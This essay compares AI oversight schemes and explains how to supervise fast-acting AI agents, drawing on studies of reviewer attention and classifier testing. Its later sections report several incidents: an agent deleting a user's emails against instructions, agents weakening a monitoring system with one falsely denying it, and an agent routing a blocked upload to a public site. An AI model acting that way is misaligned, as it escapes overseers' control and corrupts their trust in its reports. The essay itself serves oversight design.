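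The grid doesn't assign a degree of involvement to each cell, and the framework sets no threshold between high and low. This hardly matters for the food shop, but it does for a bank whose software wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred. The framework would allow one bank to call that a low probability of moderate harm and monitor the software from a distance, and another to put an officer in the loop because 2,500 of its 250,000 applicants a year would be wrongly refused.

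Companies may also consider whether a harm is physical, whether they can reverse it, and whether human involvement is feasible. The framework gives high-speed trading as a case where human involvement isn't feasible. It also describes how Grab, a ride-hailing company, left humans out of the loop when matching passengers with drivers. Grab made more than 5,000 matches a minute. If a person needed six seconds to review each match, the company would need 500 reviewers working at once, mostly to prevent slightly longer waits.

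It makes sense for Grab to consider whether human oversight is feasible, but this criterion is risky in general because a company that has built a fast and dangerous system could cite its speed as a reason to leave humans out. Under the framework, a person should therefore be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or at least shut it down safely.

### The EU's list

Under the AI Act, a developer doesn't estimate how much harm its system would do before it knows whether the oversight duties apply. It first checks whether the system has a listed use or belongs to a regulated product. Annex III of the Act groups the listed uses into eight areas:

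- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The developer can rely on this exemption in four situations. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicates. It improves something a human has already finished, such as the style of a letter. It looks for unusual patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews the result. Or it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating a file before somebody assesses it.

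None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their reliability or performance at work from personal data. The bank's credit score is therefore always high-risk.

People will dispute what counts as "preparatory". Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool that summarises the medical and service records in applications for disability benefits and highlights key details. Its employees always review the information and make the final decision. In the EU, the developer of such a tool could argue that it only prepares the official's assessment. But if the summary of a 300-page file leaves out a hospital stay, an official who relies on it may refuse the claim. Summarising a file involves a judgment about what matters, whereas a translation is meant to keep everything. It would be safer to treat such a tool as high-risk unless officials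 actually read the file. Canada largely avoids this dispute because its directive also covers systems that only assist an official's judgment.

For a high-risk system, Article 14(3) requires oversight commensurate with its risks, its autonomy and the context. Developers can build some measures into the system, such as a rule that holds back every refusal within 20 points of the cut-off, and leave others to the deployer, such as assigning an officer to read those files. The Act doesn't prescribe a human in the loop or on the loop, but people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and Article 14(4) sets out what they must be able to do.

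Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act prescribes how many people must check a result. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match separately. This duty doesn't cover systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, like a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

According to the Act's recitals, both people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the operator, and an automatic record of both confirmations in the system's logs can be enough. A stadium that uses face recognition to keep out banned fans could therefore have two guards at adjacent screens. If the second guard sees that the first has already pressed "confirm", the second check is worth much less. The word "separately" suggests that the stadium should hide the first guard's answer from the second, but the recitals don't state this explicitly.

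### Four uses under the three schemes

The table applies the schemes to an online shop, an employer, a public benefits office and a hospital. Where Singapore's framework gives no example, the entry is the most plausible reading of the grid.

| Use | Canada's directive | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping suggestions | **Does not apply:** no administrative decision | Human out of the loop | **Oversight duties do not apply:** not a listed use |
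| Screening job applicants | **Does not apply** to private employers; for federal departments, the score decides (Knockri: Level I, no human decision needed) | Severity high for the applicant; human in the loop, or over the loop if errors are rare and easy to correct | High-risk; commensurate oversight; no exemption if the system profiles applicants |
| Decision on a welfare claim | Applies to federal benefits; a human must decide from Level III | **Does not formally apply** to public bodies; by analogy, human in the loop if the claimant depends on the money | High-risk if the system assesses eligibility for essential benefits, or grants, reduces or stops them |
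| Advice to a clinician | **Does not normally apply:** treating a patient is not an administrative decision | Human in the loop | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or sorts emergency patients |

Shopping suggestions are the only use on which the schemes come close to agreeing, and there two of them agree by not applying.

The schemes differ most on job applicants. A Canadian department could let Knockri decide alone, while in the EU the same product would be high-risk because it evaluates how candidates are likely to behave at work. The Canadian score covers a particular project, including its data, safeguards and estimated effects, so the Secretariat could count the limited scope of its pilot in its favour. The EU classifies the use, so a careful pilot and a careless mass screening fall into the same category. The difference between them matters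 only when the developer and the employer decide what oversight is proportionate.

For hiring, the EU's starting point seems better. When software wrongly rejects applicants, they usually never find out why, so complaints rarely reveal the errors. Still, the Canadian pilot as planned might have protected applicants better than many systems that comply with the AI Act, because applicants could have insisted on a human interviewer.

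The Canadian unemployment model can be described as preparatory when it passes welfare claims on to officers. When it marks a claim as "no change", however, the department closes the file, usually without an officer assessing anything, so there is no later decision for the model to prepare. It would be hard to call this part of the system preparatory under the AI Act. A careful user of Singapore's grid would ask how much a missed payment matters to the claimant, which is not clear from either the word "preparatory" or the backlog.

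Singapore's framework and the AI Act both call for supervision when software advises a clinician, but they may assign it to different people. In Singapore's example, the treating doctor decides. The AI Act would also let a hospital rely partly on a specialist who monitors the software's results across all patients. Where the software diagnoses more accurately than the doctor, the specialist may well prevent more harm.

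### Rules written for one sector

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) covers only health care and sets out principles instead of using points or a grid. The first principle is to protect human autonomy, which the WHO takes to mean that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions.

The WHO proposes "human warranty", in which professionals, patients and designers together identify the critical points at which humans should supervise an algorithm, both before and after it goes into use. For software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, doctors and patients might help decide beforehand how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed cases. Once the software is in use, a group of doctors might meet each month to examine the cases it missed.

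This accounts for circumstances that a general scheme can't. A radiologist in a large hospital can ask a colleague about a doubtful image, while a nurse in a village clinic may have nobody to ask and may be using the software because there is no radiologist. If a human must interpret every image, the clinic might have to turn patients away. Participants discussing that clinic could instead agree that the nurse sends uncertain images to a doctor in the city.

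In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance distinguishes five broad uses in health: diagnosis and clinical care, use by patients, clerical work, staff training, and research. The same model may serve all five, but a mistake in a practice exam for nurses is much less dangerous than one in a prescription.

However, the result depends on who takes part in the discussion. A hospital that has already bought the software may invite mostly people who like it, and the guidance is not binding. The WHO's approach also takes more time than a questionnaire, so it suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a shop's recommendations. Like similar rules, its rule that humans stay in control of medical decisions runs into difficulty when the machine is more accurate than the doctor. Supervision before and after use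 avoids part of this difficulty, because doctors who review missed cases can correct the software without overruling it at the bedside.

### Whether self-assessment invites low ratings

In all three schemes, the organisation that first rates a system benefits from a low rating. A Canadian department scores its own system, a company in Singapore fills in its own grid, and in the EU a developer decides whether an exemption applies. Button notes that the Canadian directive's own reviews identified self-assessment and the lack of independent enforcement as limitations.

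Canada's instructions make this worse. The Secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never looked into how its system affects people with disabilities will therefore get a lower rating than one that has looked and found a problem. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers would give departments a reason to find out.

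Outside review won't necessarily catch an underrated system either. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only systems at Levels II to IV must undergo it. If a department wrongly rates its system at Level I, the system doesn't have to be reviewed by the experts who might have noticed the error.

The two assessments above don't prove that departments cheat. Departments may just automate harmless tasks first, and nobody has independently rescored these systems to see whether the ratings were too low. Letting departments rate themselves also has an advantage, since they know their programmes and an outside assessor would have to learn about them from the departments.

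The best reply is that Canada publishes the results. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to Parliament, reported seven published assessments from that department alone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads them to find out how algorithms influence his clients' cases, including decisions on whether clients may work or must separate from their spouses or children. Readers can also see the weak justifications for the unemployment model only because the department responsible for it had to publish them. Singapore's voluntary framework has no comparable public record of the grids that companies fill in.

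However, publication helps only if somebody reads the assessment and can act on it. Refugees have lawyers with a reason to read it, but a person with a dormant claim for unemployment benefit probably has no such lawyer. As a modest remedy, the Secretariat could have outsiders rescore a random sample of Level I systems each year. The draft amendment would give them some evidence to work with, because it requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and the times staff overrode the system.

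The EU relies more on penalties. A developer that claims an exemption must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market, and show them to the authorities on request. If an authority finds that the developer misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it can impose a fine. This deters deliberate evasion but is less useful against honest mistakes, which may be common. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2023) examined 106 AI systems used in companies. Under the draft law of the time, 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and the classification of the remaining 40% was unclear.

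### Whether fixed lists miss context

A list sorts systems by what they are for, but harm often depends on whom they affect. The EU's list leaves out programs that recommend drinks. This is right for most customers, but a program that learns that one customer buys vodka every evening and offers him a discount at six o'clock may do him serious harm. A company in Singapore that considered this customer would place the harm in a different cell of the grid. The EU's list also leaves out software that helps a private landlord choose tenants, unless it does something listed, such as assessing creditworthiness, even though a family that can't find a flat may suffer more than one that can't get a loan.

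A list can also include too much. An employer's program that only checks whether applicants for a driving job have entered a licence number falls under a listed use. It probably qualifies as a narrow procedural task, but the developer still has to argue this and document the argument.

Supporters of lists can reply that people know in advance which rules apply. A start-up that builds recruitment software knows before it writes any code that it must provide for oversight, and job applicants know this too. Under a points system, neither can be sure until someone answers dozens of questions, and a small change in the answers may move the system to another level. The Commission can also extend the list to new uses within the eight areas if they are as risky as those already listed. Software for choosing tenants might be added as an essential private service. The vodka discounts fit none of the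 areas, so legislators would have to amend the Act itself or rely on consumer law.

The list determines whether a system needs oversight, but the developer and the deployer must still consider context to decide how much is commensurate. The EU therefore avoids self-assessment in the first decision but relies on it in the second. A Canadian department at Level III at least knows that a human must make the final decision.

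A scheme could combine the two by using a list to set a minimum and a questionnaire to raise it. Hiring software would then always need a human who can change the result, whatever score the employer gave itself, and an employer whose applicants were unusually vulnerable would have to do more. This would remove the reward for a low score where the list applies. It would not help the customer with the vodka, who would still be protected only if somebody at the shop thought of him.

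## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can check

Canada's questionnaire, Singapore's grid and the EU's list work best when a system makes one identifiable decision, such as refusing a loan. An AI agent that handles a company's invoices makes no single decision that a person could review. For each invoice, it may open an email, read the attachment, look up the order, compare the delivery note, enter the amount in the accounts and instruct the bank. If this takes 12 actions and the company receives 300 invoices a day, a person who spent 20 seconds checking each one of the 3,600 actions would need 20 hours to check a day's work.

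Errors also carry over from one step to the next. A misread supplier number in the second step can send the money to the wrong firm even if every other step is correct. If each of the 12 actions is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 11% of invoices will involve at least one mistake.

Actions that look harmless one at a time can together cause a loss. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and the business lost money. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. A manager who approved the discounts one by one might not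 have noticed the losses adding up.

Other actions don't show in the finished work. An agent can read everybody's salary before producing a correct list of payments, and a person who checks only the list won't know that it read the salaries.

### What an agent can do and how freely it decides

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the more detailed guides to these problems. IMDA published the first version in January and version 1.5, which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, in May.

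The framework separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

An agent that can only read invoices but decides which ones look suspicious has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. At worst, it wastes an accountant's time. An agent that can pay any amount but follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy, yet it could empty the company's account if a forged invoice satisfied the procedure. A company that worries about large losses should therefore usually restrict the agent's actions before restricting its autonomy.

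IMDA prefers restrictions built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt. An agent without access to the payroll can't read it, but an agent that has only been told not to read it might. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

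The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement.

| Level | What the human does | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An accountant approves each lookup, entry and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | She approves every entry and payment, and can finish an invoice herself |
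| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails | She approves large payments and invoices that the agent can't match to an order |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work afterwards | She reads a sample of last week's payments |

The last level can fall short of what the expert group calls a "human on the loop", because an audit may happen after the money is gone.

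One agent can work at several levels. In a case study in the framework, the software company Dayos rated each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This seems better than choosing one level for the whole agent, because resetting a password and changing who can read the company's files carry very different risks.

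### Checkpoints for an agent that pays invoices

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users may also set checkpoints of their own, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. If the company runs its invoice agent mostly at the third level, the checkpoints might look like this:

| Step | Checkpoint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
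| Read invoices, orders and delivery notes | None, but the agent has no access to payroll or personnel files | Reading changes nothing; the main risk is a leak |
| Enter an invoice in the accounts | None; an accountant checks a weekly sample | She can reverse a wrong entry |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | The agent can't do this; an employee does it after phoning the supplier | One false account number misdirects every later payment |
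| Pay a matched invoice under €5,000 | No individual approval; payments wait until 4 p.m., and an accountant can hold them | A completed payment is hard to recover, but a waiting one is easy to cancel |
| Pay €5,000 or more | An accountant approves each payment | A single mistake is expensive |
| Handle an invoice that doesn't match its order or is far above the supplier's usual amount | The agent stops and asks | It may be fraud or a misreading |
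| Pay more than €150,000 in one day | The bank blocks further payments until the finance director lifts the limit | It caps the loss from any failure, including one that nobody foresaw |

IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that needs approval, but its third level requires approval only for payments above a set amount. The delay until 4 p.m. resolves this conflict by making small payments reversible for a few hours, provided somebody looks at them in time.

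A limit on single payments is easy to evade. A fraudster who wants €14,700 can send three invoices of €4,900 each. The €5,000 threshold should therefore apply to the total the agent pays one supplier in, say, a week.

The daily limit resembles an arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. The agent never receives the salaries or account numbers, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

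If 30 of the 300 daily invoices reach a checkpoint and the accountant spends five minutes on each, she needs two and a half hours a day instead of 20. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. The accountant could, for example, see the invoice next to the order and the delivery note instead of a log of the agent's actions. For complex tasks, IMDA suggests letting people edit the agent's plan before it starts, and for high-risk tasks, asking them to justify their decision in writing.

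When nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA recommends that the system refuse it by default. This works for paying invoices, where a refusal usually leads to a late fee. It would work much less well for an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation, because doing nothing can also be dangerous there.

### How often people actually check

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller one from April 2026 in which 59% did. A coding agent typically asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

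According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

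Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

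*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares an agent that asks its reviewer five questions a day with one that asks five hundred. The second agent nominally gets more oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action. The paper relies on modelling rather than experiments with people, but the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study fits its argument. Attackers may exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

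Even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

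People who are careful in other ways also skip these checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, about half carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

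Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close scrutiny, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at. This is a modest reason to show the accountant the documents themselves.

As users gain experience, they seem to supervise agents more by monitoring them and less by approving each action. Blockchain News reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

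This kind of monitoring mostly protects the user's own project. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so the rest may struggle to find out later what they missed.

### What override rates and response times reveal

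IMDA advises organisations to audit their overseers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Overseers who rarely intervene may be rubber-stamping, and those who respond quickly may be showing automation bias or fatigue.

As with the clerk who approved 15,000 loan recommendations, a low override rate alone doesn't prove that the accountant is inattentive. Her response time is better evidence. If she typically takes eight seconds, she can't have compared an invoice with an order and a delivery note. But response time becomes much less useful once she knows it is being measured, because she can open a request, wait, and then click "approve" without checking it.

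IMDA also suggests looking for overseers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. An accountant who rejects eight times as many payments as anyone else may be mistaken, or she may be the only one reading them, so the company should look at her reasons before retraining her.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A long series of approvals therefore doesn't prove that the agent deserves more freedom. The study recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on actions that can't.

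### Automated checks and rules set in advance

Since people refuse so few dangerous commands, a company might have software check commands first. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. An automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a person who was as attentive as they were to check what the classifier let through would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

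Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, but the safety organisation Apollo Research also attacked the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Users can also set rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action, and a second decided only on the actions a model passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

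| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decides on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Decides on actions that a model passes on | 10.0 | 54% |
| Sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with rules did worst, mainly because its members rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved so many more than the other groups did, though setting rules may have made them feel protected. Yan assigned some later participants to this group without randomisation, which slightly weakens the comparison.

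The few firm rules worked as intended. "Never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, and "allow" rules let 15 through. A finance director who wants limits to protect the company should therefore make most of them firm, like the ban on changing bank details, and save "ask" for cases where an accountant can find out something the agent doesn't know.

### What users need to know about an agent

IMDA wants organisations to tell users what an agent can do and decide, how it collects and uses their data, what users themselves are responsible for, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. People who deal with an agent from outside the organisation, such as customers, mainly need this information and to be told that they are dealing with an agent. Employees who work with one also need training in how it typically fails, and enough practice to do the work without it.

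The accountant should know that the agent can pay up to €5,000 without her approval, that it reads the whole invoice mailbox, and that she has to check pending payments before 4 p.m. It would also help to tell her what the agent can't do. In another of IMDA's case studies, the software company Workday gives users of its recruitment agent a factsheet stating that the agent doesn't make hiring decisions.

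Telling users about their responsibilities can easily shift blame onto them. IMDA gives the example of asking users to double-check all the information an agent provides. An accountant who handles 300 invoices a day can't do that, and a notice telling her to would mostly protect the company after a mistake.

A supplier whose invoice the agent keeps rejecting might never see the agent's interface, so the rejection notice should include the name and phone number of someone who can review the invoice.

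### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not a listed use. An agent that runs an employer's recruitment, from choosing tests to rejecting candidates, would be. The argument that such an agent can't comply runs roughly as follows:

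1. People must be able to notice when the system goes wrong, and to override or stop it.
2. They can do this only if they can follow its behaviour and step in before it causes harm.
3. An agent acts too fast, and in too many steps, for anyone to follow.
4. Slowing it down until somebody can follow it removes the reason for using an agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar argument and add that the usual emergency tools may fail too. Someone has to foresee the events that should trigger a kill switch. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent rejections to 500 applicants. They also think the Act requires developers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to implement them.

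Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that nobody can follow every action an agent takes, but argue that oversight does not require this. They apply Baum and Laux's idea of anticipatory oversight to agents. In their approach, a person sets limits in advance, including values the agent must respect and conditions under which it must hand over to a human, and revises them after reading the agent's records and reasons.

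For example, a recruiter might tell the agent never to reject anyone for a gap in employment and to refer every applicant with a foreign degree to her. When she reads the records on Friday, she finds that it has rejected nearly all applicants over 55. No single rejection would have revealed this pattern, so in this respect she oversees the agent better than someone who approved each rejection separately.

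The wording of Article 14 allows this reading. If an employer uses the agent for a year, it is still "in use" on the Friday when the recruiter changes its limits. But overseers must also be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and her change comes too late for the applicants the agent rejected on Monday. Baum and colleagues therefore want to keep live intervention and have the limits determine when it happens, for instance by making the agent stop when it is uncertain. This makes the second step of the argument much less damaging, but only for problems that the limits can detect.

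Baum and colleagues also disagree with Gardhouse and colleagues about deployers. They think that setting the limits could fall under Article 26, which requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use.

Their reply defends only agents that meet three conditions: the limits express reasons, people can compare the agent's behaviour with those limits, and revisions change what the agent does. They doubt that current systems meet these conditions, and conclude that companies should postpone using high-risk agents until the agents do. They leave open whether Article 14 also forbids such use.

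### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

Limits and monitoring protect people only if the agent can't change them. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The agents were working on routine internal coding tasks. Each considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, and one later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe, but said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

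An agent can get around a limit without being hostile. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

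For this reason, the bank should enforce the €150,000 limit rather than leaving it to the agent's own software, and the agent should not be able to edit its log. The accountant also shouldn't rely on the agent's report that it has followed the rules.

OpenAI's safety account of November 2026 describes a central system that can halt its models' work. Such a system is a sensible last resort because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But someone still has to notice a reason to use it, so it can't replace monitoring.

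### When limits set in advance count as human oversight

An automatic limit on an agent is a safety device that, like a fuse, can work without anyone watching. It becomes part of human oversight only if people use it to supervise the agent. Someone who understands the work has to set the limit, find out when the agent reaches it, and be able to tighten it or stop the agent in time.

Suppose the agent reaches the €150,000 limit at 11 a.m. If the finance director gets an alert, finds 40 invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist and cancels the payments before 4 p.m., she is overseeing the agent. If the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, the limit still stops further payments, but the 40 false invoices are paid with the others.

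The automated classifier is not a human overseer either, though it may well prevent more harm than a tired reviewer, and a company could reasonably prefer it. This matters under the expert group's compensation rule, which calls for stricter governance to make up for missing oversight. A company that counts its automated limits as both the oversight and the stricter governance has only one safeguard.

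Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that limits set in advance create an illusion of control. A company can produce a long list of rules and a schedule of inspections without changing what the agent does. A simple check is to ask when someone last changed a limit because of something in the records. If no one ever has, the inspections are probably a formality, though the original limits may have been very good.

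Limits also can't replace a hearing for an applicant who thinks that the agent misjudged her, however good the recruiter's rules are.

It can be difficult to prove afterwards that a human was able to step in. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that an ordinary log shows what an agent did and when, but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it. If a company's log shows only that the bank released 270 payments at 4 p.m., the accountant who was meant to check them may have had all afternoon, or she may have received the list at 3.58. The company would also have to record when she received the list and whether she had the authority to hold the payments that day.
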